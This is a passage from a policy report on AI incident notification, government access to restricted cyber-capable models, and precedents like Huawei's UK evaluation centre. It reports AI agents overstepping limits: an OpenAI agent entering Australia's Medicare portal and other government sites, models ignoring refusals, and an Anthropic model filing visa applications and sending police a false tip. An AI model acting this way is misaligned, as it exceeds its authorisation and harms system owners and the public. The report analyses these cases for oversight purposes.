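The Australian plan includes both model evaluations and incident reports, which the wider debate often confuses. A government can learn what a model can do and how it tends to behave by evaluating it, and what an agent did to a particular system from an incident report. Australia could have tested the same model many times without learning that an agent had opened files on the Medicare portal. Services Australia also could not tell from OpenAI's email how often the model would do such a thing again.

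Sharing an incident report also carries different risks from sharing a model. A government that receives a report mostly learns about its own server, so the usual objections to sharing a model, such as the risk of distillation or espionage, barely apply.

Australia's Department of Home Affairs had already advised agencies in May that they "do not need access to the most advanced frontier AI models to stay protected", as quoted in iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI*. It told them to get the basics of security right instead. The Medicare breach mostly supports this advice, since Kwon said the intrusion was "not super-sophisticated" and the portal was an ageing system. But good basic security does not replace a warning from the developer when an intruder has got in unnoticed.

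### What would have helped Australia

A prompt warning would have helped most. If OpenAI had sent its warning on 12 August and Services Australia had responded as quickly as it later did, the portal would have been offline by 17 August, about four weeks earlier than it was. The flaw remained open to anyone else who found it during those weeks, although no published evidence suggests that anyone did.

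The agency also needed OpenAI's logs. Its staff spent days searching their own records to check that the agent had done only what the email described. With a full, timestamped record of the agent's actions, they could have compared it with their own and looked for anything missing from either. OpenAI had offered a briefing and supporting evidence in its first email, so Australia was responsible for part of this delay.

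Sending one national body a list of affected systems would have shown how far the problem went. An agency that hears only about its own portal can't warn the others. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that Albanese named three other sites the agent might have touched, two of them run by state governments. Marles said the agent's activity there appeared normal. By the October hearing, the count had risen to at least five federal and state sites, with non-public data taken from some of them.

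Finally, each side needed to know whom to call. The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's signals intelligence and cyber defence agency, contacted OpenAI's local staff on 16 September. The next day it helped to arrange a call with the security team in San Francisco, which was set for five days later. OpenAI had used the normal channel for reporting a flaw, which suits an outside researcher who has noticed a weakness. But OpenAI was reporting a break-in by its own agent, and its staff in Australia could have phoned. Services Australia needed an inbox that someone reads at night and at weekends.

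OpenAI could have provided all of this without giving Australia access to any model.

### Whether testing access would have made a difference

Australia opened an AI Safety Institute in early 2026. An institute with access to OpenAI's models that spring might have found that they sometimes ignore a refusal, as AISI later found in its tests of agents. OpenAI might then have restricted its agents' internet access before June. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told The Straits Times that testers should examine the methods agents use as well as whether they complete the task. Such a test would have been the most likely to expose the problem.

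Testing by the institute might have made the breach less likely, but it is hard to claim more than that. The institute would have needed the internal model, without its usual safeguards, before OpenAI ran its own evaluation. It would also have had to choose a test that revealed the problem and persuade OpenAI to act on the result. Even AISI, which has far more experience, let models take unsanctioned actions on the live internet in July.

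Testing would not have revealed the breach afterwards either, because the evidence was in OpenAI's records. By October OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of data for similar incidents, using around 7,000 dedicated processors. Evaluators working inside the company could in principle examine such records, but they would have to search the same amount of data with fewer machines.

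Services Australia might have gained more by using a cyber model to look for flaws in the portal. However, the break-in was unsophisticated, so an ordinary security test or a public model might have found the flaw too. The agency's own testers helped confirm the flaw within days of reading OpenAI's email. Following the review's advice to shut down or isolate systems that don't need an internet connection would also have removed some of the risk, at much lower cost.

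### The case for a duty to notify

When a developer's agent breaks into a government's system, that government needs to know, whether or not it is a close US ally, so that it can repair the damage and answer to its citizens. Ranking allies makes some sense for restricted models, because the recipient could use them against others, but much less for a report about the recipient's own server. The US government seems to accept some version of this, since it announced a channel for AI incidents with China in September.

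Australia's high rank did not help it much. It belongs to the Five Eyes and its deputy prime minister could get a meeting with Altman, yet it waited 30 days for a warning after OpenAI discovered the breach. A government with fewer contacts at OpenAI might wait longer. The problem also extends beyond one portal. OpenAI says it has informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents in which agents did things their users had not intended.

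Developers might now report breaches sooner even without a law. Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, told the committee that his company would already notify Australian authorities within days, or sooner. But Anthropic had found no Australian case, so that promise is untested there. Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* points out that companies currently decide for themselves whether to disclose such incidents. Both OpenAI and Anthropic said they would welcome mandatory reporting, which makes it harder for either to call it unworkable.

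Australia can enforce such a duty only against companies that want to do business there. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reports that the planned standards would cover frontier AI companies that want to operate in the country. An agent can reach servers in countries where its developer sells nothing, so a smaller country would have little leverage. The developer's home government could close this gap by requiring the developer to notify every affected government.

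### The limits of notice

Notice comes only after the harm has happened and somebody has detected it. If Australia had required notice within 72 hours of discovery, OpenAI would have had to write by 14 August, 27 days earlier than it did but still 57 days after the breach. A deadline that starts at discovery also gives careless companies an advantage, because a company that never checks its logs never has anything to report. The duty would therefore have to include keeping and searching records of what agents do.

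Companies may also hesitate if a report could be used to prosecute them. The Australian review suggests protecting those who disclose incidents, much as existing rules limit how the government uses what companies tell it about cyber attacks. It also suggests exploring a criminal offence for developers that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent their models from causing harm. Australia could do both, but it should spell out what a report protects a company from. Otherwise, companies' lawyers may insist on the kind of long internal investigation that delayed OpenAI's email.

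Early notice can expose a flaw before anyone has fixed it. Tony Burke, Australia's home affairs minister, said the time between a flaw being detected and attackers using it had fallen from about two and a half years to about 10 hours. Services Australia took more than five days to take the portal offline, so a leak on the first day would have left attackers plenty of time. The risk of a leak is a reason to send the details securely, but not to withhold them from the one organisation that can fix the system.

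If many governments use the flawed software, the same caution applies here as with ENISA's findings, and governments whose systems the agent did not enter could wait for the fix. The developer could immediately tell an affected government which system was breached and when, and give the technical details only to those who need them for the repair.

The affected government may want secrecy as well. On 18 September, officials worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they did. The security chief at Services Australia planned to ask the company not to publish anything unless both sides agreed. That was reasonable while investigators were checking for further damage, but the portal had been offline for three days, so publicity could no longer lead attackers to it. A duty to tell governments about an incident should therefore not let them keep it secret indefinitely.

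The home government may want to hear about a breach first, much as the White House wanted to test new models before Britain did. It has a reasonable case if the incident reveals a flaw that its own agencies also need to repair. That could justify withholding some technical details for a few days, but not hiding the breach itself, because the victim's system remains vulnerable in the meantime.

### The US statement of 9 October

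Three days after Kwon's hearing, the White House's new AI policy task force, the Super Intelligence Force, announced that developers must report security incidents. Anthropic had just disclosed that one of its models submitted 20 visa applications through the State Department's website during testing. Philadelphia police also said that an Anthropic model sent them a false tip about a murder. The task force's statement, published in full in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026), calls notification and repair "not optional" and requires companies to "immediately disclose incidents involving their models".

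The task force's statement does not make clear whether it covers foreign victims. The task force told Anthropic to be open with "the entities involved and the public" and to help "affected entities and any harmed Americans". Services Australia could count as an affected entity, since the phrase has no geographical limit. But the statement never mentions foreign governments. The task force bases the duty on the US government's responsibility to protect its own systems and citizens, and tells companies to cooperate with federal and state law enforcement. An Australian official could cite the general wording in a complaint to OpenAI, but would have trouble showing that the task force had Australia in mind.

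The duty may not be binding even when the victims are American. Curi and colleagues found that the statement did not explain penalties or enforcement. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force held its first official meeting a week later and did not discuss any new laws or rules. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports that the task force's chair, Jay Clayton, said on 17 October that it was still developing the reporting process and that mandatory reporting was under consideration. The task force's recommendations are due by February 2027.

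The planned system is meant to give the US government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. If it works, American officials could learn of a break-in at a foreign ministry before the ministry does. Nothing announced so far would require them to pass on the warning. The task force could fix this by requiring developers to notify the owner of an affected system, in any country, at the same time as they notify the US government.

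## China and other governments without privileged access

Australia could get a meeting with OpenAI's chief executive, but many governments cannot. China, the main American rival in AI, is the least likely to receive a restricted American model. But China has strong developers of its own, and several publish their model weights. The United States and Britain did not have privileged access to the Chinese model Kimi K3.

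### Who has been left out

China's government does not seem to have formally asked for access to Mythos. The closest known attempt came in the spring, at a meeting in Singapore organised by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank. Ámbito's *China intentó acceder a un avanzado modelo de inteligencia artificial de Anthropic* reports that a member of a Chinese think tank asked Anthropic for access and that the company refused. American officials thought she probably had Beijing's approval. The Business Times' *China is getting more anxious about Mythos ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* reports that by August, officials in Beijing were asking why Anthropic denied China the model for normal purposes. They also worried that the United States could use it as a weapon against them.

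Privileged access only loosely follows American alliances. India's cyber agency has access to Mythos, although India is not a treaty ally. The June order covered citizens of Canada, Japan and South Korea, which are allies, on the same terms as Chinese citizens. The proposal in Congress to favour the Five Eyes would help Canada but leave Japan and South Korea in the same group as India and China.

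Woodward and Rogoyski call the United States and China "producer states" and describe all other countries as "dependent states" to varying degrees. A poor dependent state has little to offer a developer in return for access, because it has no famous testing institute and is not a large market. It usually has to wait for the public version of a model or for someone else's fix.

### Kimi K3 and the Western testers

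Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish the weights by 27 July. On 23 July, the British and American institutes published their results in the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

The two institutes needed no invitation because Moonshot had already released the model, though not yet its weights. Without the weights, they presumably used the model over a network, but they do not explain how they connected to it. They ran only some of their tests, which they attributed to how the model was hosted. Sending private tasks to a Chinese company's servers may also reveal them to that company, but the institutes do not give this as a reason.

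The main test was The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step attack on a simulated company network. AISI's earlier results on the same range put K3's score in context:

| Model | Released in 2026 | Average steps completed | Runs finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February | 16 | None |
| Mythos Preview, first version | April | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| GLM-5.2 (Chinese, open-weight) | June | 11 | None |
| Kimi K3 | July | 17 | 1 of 10 |
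| Leading US models at the time of the K3 test | Various | 28.5 | 6 or 7 of 10 for the best |

K3's average was about the same as Opus 4.6's, a model five months older. K3 also finished once, which Opus 4.6 had never done. Mythos Preview finished three times, but ten runs are too few to tell whether the difference between it and K3 is real. K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, the set of browser flaws on which it never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The institutes based their estimate of K3's overall hacking ability on this benchmark alone.

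The institutes had switched off the American models' system-level safeguards to measure their full ability. K3's safeguards were on, but did not stop it from attempting attacks. The comparison therefore understates how useful K3 is to an ordinary attacker. Fable 5's safeguards will probably block a request for an exploit from someone without special access, while K3 will at least attempt it, so K3 may be more useful to that person even though it is the weaker model.

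### What open weights do to privileged access

TechInformed reports that Moonshot later published K3's weights under a custom licence that lets others run the model on their own machines. Governments therefore no longer need privileged access to K3, and an agency can use it without sending its code to a foreign company. The June order gave agencies another reason to consider open models, and Fortune (2026) expected the order to help Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot.

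Testing before release matters more for open-weight models than for hosted ones. Anthropic could repair Fable 5's safeguards for every user after Amazon's discovery. If AISI finds a dangerous ability in an open-weight model after publication, Moonshot can improve the next version but cannot recall the copies people have already downloaded. Britain and the United States have good reason to want access to Chinese models before release, just as AISI wants access to American ones. They tested K3 only a few days before its weights came out, and there is no sign that their findings affected Moonshot's plans.

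Foreign governments could also lose access to new Chinese weights. *China Weighs National Security Law Against AI Theft* (2026) relays a Reuters report that Chinese officials had talked with companies including Alibaba and ByteDance about limiting access to the country's leading models. A government that already had K3 could keep using it but might not get its successor. Woodward and Rogoyski think open-weight models, as a hedge against losing American access, are more capable than people commonly assume but also more exposed to politics.

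### How long a head start lasts

If an open-weight model soon matches a restricted one, privileged access is only a temporary advantage. In July, UK AISI tried to measure how long open-weight models take to catch up in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It tested two Chinese open-weight models, looked for an older closed model with a similar score for each, and counted the months between the two releases.

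GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, came out in June. On 70 short hacking tasks, it did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On The Last Ones, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek's V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks. AISI summarised these results as a lag of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) also found the model's cyber abilities similar to those of Opus 4.6.

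The EU's 156-day wait for Mythos, from 7 April to 10 September, shows what these numbers could mean in practice. The table adds three possible lags to the April date:

| Assumed lag | Open-weight model matches Mythos Preview | Position of an agency that waited 156 days |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 7 August 2026 | 34 days late |
| 7 months | 7 November 2026 | 58 days ahead |
| 10 months, the longest lag in 2025 | 7 February 2027 | 150 days ahead |

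With a four-month lag, attackers could have downloaded an equivalent model before ENISA started. With a seven-month lag, the wait would have used up almost three quarters of the head start.

ENISA was probably further ahead than the first row suggests. It received Mythos 5, which Anthropic launched on 9 June, so the same lag of 4 to 7 months would put it 29 to 121 days ahead of an open-weight equivalent. AISI also warns that its estimate does not predict whether open models will repeat the jump made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. K3 came out 100 days after Mythos Preview and was still well behind the best American models. Ámbito reports that US officials and people in the industry thought the two new models had extended the American lead over China from about six months to at least nine.

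The gap could even be longer than seven months. On The Last Ones, DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model seven months older that was not among the best at hacking even when it was new. However, AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it did not tune its setup to them. In attackers' hands, a model that finds half as many flaws as Mythos would still be dangerous to an organisation that hasn't fixed them.

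A short lag also limits what the United States gains by excluding China. Exclusion gives defenders some extra months, which help only if they use the time to fix their software.

### Why a rival is a harder case than an ally

China's government could use Mythos to break into American networks, much as a state-sponsored Chinese group used Anthropic's coding agent for espionage in 2025. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said in November that American companies' lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). China also has more reason than most governments to keep secret any flaw it finds.

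The other danger is distillation, which a rival company can do with a large number of the model's answers and without its weights. The White House accused Chinese entities this spring of "industrial-scale" efforts to steal American technology, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. After K3 came out, Bessent raised the possibility of sanctioning developers found to have stolen intellectual property. China's commerce ministry said it would take "all necessary measures" in response. None of this establishes that Moonshot copied an American model.

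Distillation is a weak reason to deny China the public version of a model, since a determined company can probably reach that version through customers in other countries. It is a much better reason to withhold the version without cyber safeguards. The public version refuses to write most exploits, so a copier gets few examples to learn from. The Decoder suggests in a headline that distillation may explain K3's wide gap on exploits. If so, giving a Chinese agency Mythos 5 could supply the missing examples. Anthropic could limit the number of questions, but an agency needs to ask many to scan a large country's software. A limit tight enough to prevent copying would also make the model much less useful for defence.

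### What exclusion costs

Exclusion adds to suspicion of American AI companies in China. Wu Xinbo, an expert on the United States at Fudan University, told The Business Times that people in China worry about these companies collecting customers' data and sharing it with the US government or military. In *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, Zhang (2026) translates a popular blog post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher who wants the most advanced AI to be cheap and open to everyone and does not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to provide it. Liu is only one researcher, but people who share his views have a motive to publish the weights of stronger models, which would shorten the head start of those with access to restricted models.

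Access probably would not end this suspicion. The United States would allow API access at most, and a Chinese ministry that used it would leave a record of its weak points with an American company, which is the kind of exposure Wu describes. China would feel safer with a copy of the weights, but the United States has strong reasons to refuse.

Excluding China may also leave other countries less safe. A criminal who takes over a badly protected server in one country can use it to attack a bank in another, and banks and manufacturers everywhere have suppliers in China. Chinese organisations already get security updates for American software, such as a hospital's browser, so the remaining risk is in software that only they use. Other countries would benefit somewhat from repairs to that software, but not enough to justify giving a rival government a model it could use to attack their own.

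The case for withholding restricted models from China is therefore strong. It would be stronger if American companies had to release fixes quickly, because withholding the models doesn't protect anyone from a flaw that is still unpatched when the next open-weight model finds it.

### What poorer and non-allied states can claim

Chinese diplomats present open access to AI as a global cause. In November, the foreign ministry's Mao Ning called AI a common asset of humanity and urged countries not to form closed blocs, according to UA.News' *China urges against dividing countries into blocs in AI development*. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* quotes another spokesman, Guo Jiakun, who wants the United Nations to have the central role in governing AI. China would benefit from both ideas, and its officials were discussing limits on Chinese models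 that year. But poorer states have their own case for open access, whatever China's motives.

Governments without privileged access run much of the same software as everyone else and will face the same attackers, often with fewer people to install fixes, so they have a strong claim to be warned of flaws and given fixes. Thai users, for example, benefited from CERT Polska's router findings without any access to the model. These governments have a weaker claim to use a restricted model. As Woodward and Rogoyski point out, most successful break-ins still exploit basic failings, so a ministry with unpatched servers and default passwords should spend its money on those first.

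When such a ministry does need a model, an open one may suit it better. AISI calculated that, at the companies' advertised prices, a full attempt at The Last Ones would cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. V4-Pro gets less far, but on tasks that both models solved every time, it cost $0.28 per task, compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5. A small agency checking its own code for ordinary mistakes could accept the weaker model, run it on its own machines, and spend the savings on staff.

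This leaves a gap for software that matters greatly to a poor country but that nobody else examines, such as its tax system. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that smaller states pool their resources regionally. A shared team could apply for access on behalf of several governments, so the developer would have one set of users to check. However, each government would have to trust the team with its code.

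### Sharing fixes, test results and warnings

Governments and developers can share much of what makes a model useful for defence without sharing the model. Published fixes and AISI's published test results help rivals and allies alike. Microsoft has given Chinese security firms advance notice of unpatched flaws, but sharing such notice is riskier because the recipient can attack before the fix arrives. Telling a country that an AI agent has broken into its systems carries much less risk.

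The United States and China have agreed to share such warnings. At a summit in Beijing in May, Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to start a dialogue on AI. Bessent said then that the two countries would set up a "protocol", particularly to keep the models away from non-state actors. The first talks took place in September, during trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

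On 25 September, after Xi's visit to Washington, the White House announced a regular dialogue and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. China confirmed both the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two statements, which match closely except that the American one uses Trump's preferred term, "SI" (super intelligence), instead of "AI". InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) points out that the announcement gave no date for the channel to open and did not make clear which incidents would count or what each side would share.

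VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* cites experts who disagree about the threshold. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks a likely trigger is an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. If the Medicare breach in Australia had happened in China, it would have met Triolo's threshold but probably not Chan's, because the portal held only statistics and officials rated the impact as low.

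A low threshold would catch more problems before they became serious. But OpenAI alone has notified more than 100 organisations, and if the channel carried every such case, officials might miss the urgent ones. The two governments could use ordinary contacts between their cyber agencies for minor breaches and keep the channel for cases that are dangerous, still under way, or easy to mistake for a deliberate attack. The last kind is the best reason to have a channel, because a Chinese official who finds an American AI agent inside a power company's network cannot easily tell an accident from an attack. A prompt call from Washington could prevent retaliation.

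Triolo adds that each government would first need a rule requiring its own companies to report serious incidents. The United States was still working on its rule in October. Until it has one, American officials might hear of an incident from the press, as European officials sometimes did. China would also have to believe the warning. An attacker could call a deliberate break-in an accident, so the warning would need to include technical evidence, such as the agent's logs. Both governments may be reluctant to share that evidence.

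Progress since September has been slow. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the two countries were "establishing" the channel, so it was apparently not yet working. According to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), he also expected them to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. The countries would share methods, not models, and both could benefit if the exchange led Chinese developers to test open-weight models more thoroughly before publishing them. HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026) reports that he warned the countries should have no illusions about their differences.

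Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. Xi called for more coordination on AI's safety risks, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's remote access to advanced chips, and China objected. Neither government appears to have announced that the separate AI talks planned for November took place, or that the incident channel has opened. The presidents are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

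## Earlier cases of sharing guarded technology with foreign governments

Governments sought access to other countries' guarded technology long before Mythos. Since 2003, Microsoft has let foreign governments, including Russia's and China's, read the source code of Windows. Britain spent a decade examining equipment from the Chinese company Huawei. America's allies have relied for even longer on GPS, the satellite navigation system that the US military runs. These arrangements have lasted long enough to provide evidence on questions the AI cases can't yet answer, such as whether a government that inspects a foreign product comes to trust it.

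### Microsoft's source code

Source code is the version of a program that people write and can read. Most software companies keep it secret and sell only the compiled version that a computer runs, so customers can't easily check the program for mistakes or hidden back doors. By 2003, open-source software, whose code anyone may read, was becoming more popular with security-conscious agencies. Microsoft then announced its Government Security Program, which let some governments see its source code. Bekker (2003), in *Microsoft Opens Source Code to Some Governments*, reported that many people saw the program as an attempt to make open source less appealing.

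In 2003 Microsoft offered governments free access to Windows source code through a tool for reading it, and invited officials to Redmond to see how it tested the software and to talk to its security experts (Microsoft, 2003). Officials had to visit the campus to read the most sensitive sections, according to Directions on Microsoft's *Government Access to Source Code Expanded* (2003). NATO and a Russian agency were the first to sign. Microsoft excluded countries under US trade embargoes, such as Cuba and Iran, according to Route Fifty's *Microsoft to let national governments review source code* (2003). By September 2004 the programme had about 30 members, including China, and Microsoft had added the code of its Office products, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Government Source Code Review Program Expanded to Office* (2004).

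The programme seems to have helped Microsoft with at least one wary customer. Boris Girichev, who headed the Russian body that signed, said the lack of source code had limited his government's desire to use Microsoft products. But he said this in Microsoft's press release on launch day, before the agreement could have produced any findings. Each government decides whether to disclose that it takes part, so there is little public evidence of what the inspectors found or whether they trusted Windows more afterwards. The programme still exists, which suggests that governments find it worth having, but because it is free, they might keep using it even if it were only slightly useful.

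Microsoft now lets officials browse and search the code of Windows, Office, SharePoint and other products through a read-only web portal. Officials who can only read the code can't build a program from it and compare the result with the copy on a ministry's computers, so they must trust Microsoft that the two match.

This kind of inspection is less useful for AI models than for Windows. A skilled programmer can learn a good deal about what Windows does by reading its code, but officials would learn almost nothing about how a model behaves from reading its weights, so they would have to run it. The closest equivalent to reading Windows code is therefore the testing that AISI does, possibly along with inspection of training data and monitoring systems.

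Microsoft was also letting these governments inspect a product they could already buy, which is closer to a European regulator examining Fable 5 than to ENISA using Mythos. A government could still look for flaws in what it read and keep them secret, and Microsoft accepted that risk with Russia and China. The programme therefore shows that an American company can give even rival governments some access to a guarded product, but not that it should give them a tool for attacking everyone else's products.

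### Britain's inspection of Huawei

Britain's arrangement with Huawei is much better documented publicly. In 2005 the British telecoms company BT signed a contract for Huawei equipment. British intelligence agencies later warned that the Chinese state might exploit flaws in the equipment to spy on calls or disrupt the network. In November 2010 Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury under an agreement with the government. Huawei paid for the centre and employed its staff, but the staff were British citizens whom the government had vetted.

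*Foreign involvement in the Critical National Infrastructure* (2013), a report by Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee, called the centre a "self-policing arrangement" and said that GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, should employ the staff. It also found that Huawei didn't begin releasing all the code the centre needed until March 2012, 16 months after the centre opened. Two of the five British network operators that used Huawei equipment didn't use the centre at all.

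The UK government kept the evaluation centre's staff on Huawei's payroll. Its review, the UK Government's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre* (2013), argued that employees could get access to Huawei's products, code and engineers more easily than outsiders, partly because Huawei had confidentiality agreements with hundreds of suppliers. To protect the centre's independence, the review proposed an oversight board chaired by a senior GCHQ official, with a Huawei executive as deputy chair. It also proposed that outside auditors check every year that Huawei's headquarters was not interfering with the centre.

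This compromise worked better than the committee had feared. The auditors, Ernst & Young, were satisfied with the centre's independence, and the board published unwelcome findings even though a Huawei executive sat on it. In its *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2016 Annual Report* (2016), the board said the centre had provided assurance that any risks to national security were "sufficiently mitigated". Two years later, in its *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2017 Annual Report*, which covers 2017–18, the board said it could offer "only limited assurance".

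The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2020* (2020), which covers 2019, explains why. The centre, which had 39 staff at the end of that year, evaluated 42 products and found serious and systematic defects in how Huawei wrote software. Some flaws were so critical that operators had to take extraordinary measures to protect their networks. Huawei fixed those flaws but introduced another major problem in the process. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which directed the work, did not believe the Chinese state had caused the defects.

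The inspectors found bad engineering that any attacker could exploit, but this didn't reveal the company's intentions, which had been Britain's original worry. A clean result wouldn't have revealed them either. GCHQ had told the committee that the equipment contained over a million lines of code and that nobody could be confident of having found everything. A competent spy would also try to make a deliberate flaw look like an ordinary mistake.

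Inspection gave Britain knowledge, which was perhaps more useful than trust. The board said it could offer even limited assurance only because the centre's work had given Britain a fairly good understanding of the defects. According to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021), Huawei fixed every flaw that the centre reported in 2020, although the board saw no overall improvement in the quality of the company's software. Huawei and the operators were also replacing or updating circuit boards that ran an outdated operating system. The share they had dealt with rose from 17% at the end of 2019 to three quarters a year later.

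Huawei cooperated partly because it wanted to sell equipment in Britain and to reassure other countries. AI developers have a similar reason to cooperate with AISI. But the British government could tell operators to stop buying from Huawei, and AISI has no comparable power over a model that its developer doesn't sell in Britain.

AISI could borrow a method from the centre, which checked that the source code Huawei gave it produced the software in British networks. By the end of 2019 the centre had confirmed this for eight versions of Huawei's products. A tester who uses a model over a network similarly can't be sure that it is the model customers will get, because the developer may change it between the test and the launch. The developer could publish a cryptographic hash of the weights it gave AISI and let an auditor confirm that customers get the same weights.

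### How American sanctions stopped the inspections

In May 2019, the United States put Huawei on its Entity List, a trade blacklist. The listing also covered Huawei's British subsidiary and the centre, which belonged to that subsidiary. At first this only delayed some of the centre's tools and equipment. Then, in May 2020, the US government issued a rule aimed mainly at Huawei's chip supply, which extended the controls to products that Huawei had made or designed with American technology. According to the NCSC, Huawei could no longer send affected products, or their technical details, to its own evaluation centre. The rule therefore stopped the centre's British-directed team from examining equipment in British networks.

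Huawei and the NCSC got round this in November 2020 by moving the centre into a new company that was not on the list. The larger problem was that Huawei would still have to redesign its products without American technology, using new and untested tools, and the NCSC thought it might be impossible to gain confidence in the results. In July the government had banned purchases of new Huawei 5G equipment after the end of the year and ordered operators to remove what they had by the end of 2027 (UK Government, *Huawei to be removed from UK 5G networks by 2027*).

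The June 2026 order affected AISI in a similar way. Both times, British inspectors were caught by a broad rule that the US government does not seem to have aimed at them, and an exemption for approved inspectors would have avoided the problem. In 2020, however, British operators could buy from another supplier, such as Sweden's Ericsson. Britain has no such alternative with AI, because the other leading frontier models are also American.

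### Early notice of software flaws

The Microsoft Active Protections Program gives security companies details of flaws in Microsoft's products shortly before the fixes come out. The companies use the details to block attacks on customers who haven't yet installed the fixes. Members are private companies, not governments, but the same reasoning applies to giving an allied cyber agency early access to Mythos. Defenders need a head start, but any recipient might leak what it is given.

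One member did leak details it had received from Microsoft. In March 2012, code for exploiting a newly fixed Windows flaw appeared in public. Microsoft's *Proof of concept code available for MS12-020* (2012) confirmed that the company had given members details of the flaw in advance under a strict confidentiality agreement. According to SecurityWeek, people traced the leak using markers in the public code that Microsoft's own security team used, and the intermediary through which the researcher had reported the flaw denied leaking anything. In *MAPP update taking action to decrease risk of information disclosure*, Wee (2012) then named Hangzhou DPTech, a Chinese security company, as having broken its agreement. Microsoft expelled it and tightened its controls. Wee did not say whether DPTech had leaked the details on purpose, or to whom.

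The evidence for a second leak, in 2025, is much weaker. That July, hackers exploited flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software. They broke into more than 400 government agencies and companies, including the US nuclear weapons agency, according to Claims Journal's *Microsoft Curbs Early Access for Chinese Firms to Notifications About Cybersecurity Flaws* (2025). ProPublica reports that Microsoft's analysis dated the first attacks to 7 July, the day before its first fix. BusinessWorld's *Microsoft scales back Chinese access to cyber early warning system* reports that several security experts suspected a leak from the early-notice programme, and Microsoft investigated.

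| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Hangzhou DPTech broke its confidentiality agreement in 2012 | Microsoft's investigation, after markers in the leaked code pointed to the programme |
| Hackers used the SharePoint flaws before the first fix in 2025 | Microsoft's analysis |
| Some of those hackers worked for the Chinese state | Microsoft's attribution |
| They learned of the flaws from a member of the programme | Suspicion, based largely on timing |

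An attack the day before a fix could mean that a member leaked the details, but hackers could also have found the flaws themselves. The attacks on MikroTik's routers in 2026 also began before the fix came out, and nobody has shown that a leak caused them.

Without waiting for proof of a leak, Microsoft restricted members of its early-warning program in countries where companies must report flaws to their government, including China, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws* (2025). Security Affairs' *After SharePoint attacks, Microsoft stops sharing PoC exploit code with China* reports that these members now get general written descriptions instead of working exploit code. This was a sensible response even if nobody had leaked anything in 2025, because a Chinese company that obeyed such a law would give its government details of an unpatched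 flaw without any employee acting dishonestly. Microsoft also kept giving the affected companies some information, whereas the US Commerce Department cut off every foreign user of Fable 5 after a single jailbreak. Customers of the companies Microsoft restricted may still get worse protection while they wait to install a fix.

Microsoft's test is based on where the information is likely to end up. That is a better criterion than whether a country is an ally, but it would be awkward for some allies, because a cyber agency that gets Mythos is itself part of the government. Britain's NCSC, for example, grew out of GCHQ, and its head sits on GCHQ's board. A developer that applied the test strictly would want to know whether the agency must share the flaws it finds with intelligence officers who could use them.

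A cyber agency with Mythos could also do more harm than a member of Microsoft's programme. Members learn of one flaw at a time, usually just before a fix makes it much less valuable, whereas an agency with Mythos might find flaws that nobody else knows about or is working to fix. But a developer that logs the model's use can trace a leak more easily than Microsoft could in 2012. If an attacker used a flaw that only one agency had found with the model, the developer could match it to that agency's logs, although it couldn't rule out that the attacker had found the flaw independently.

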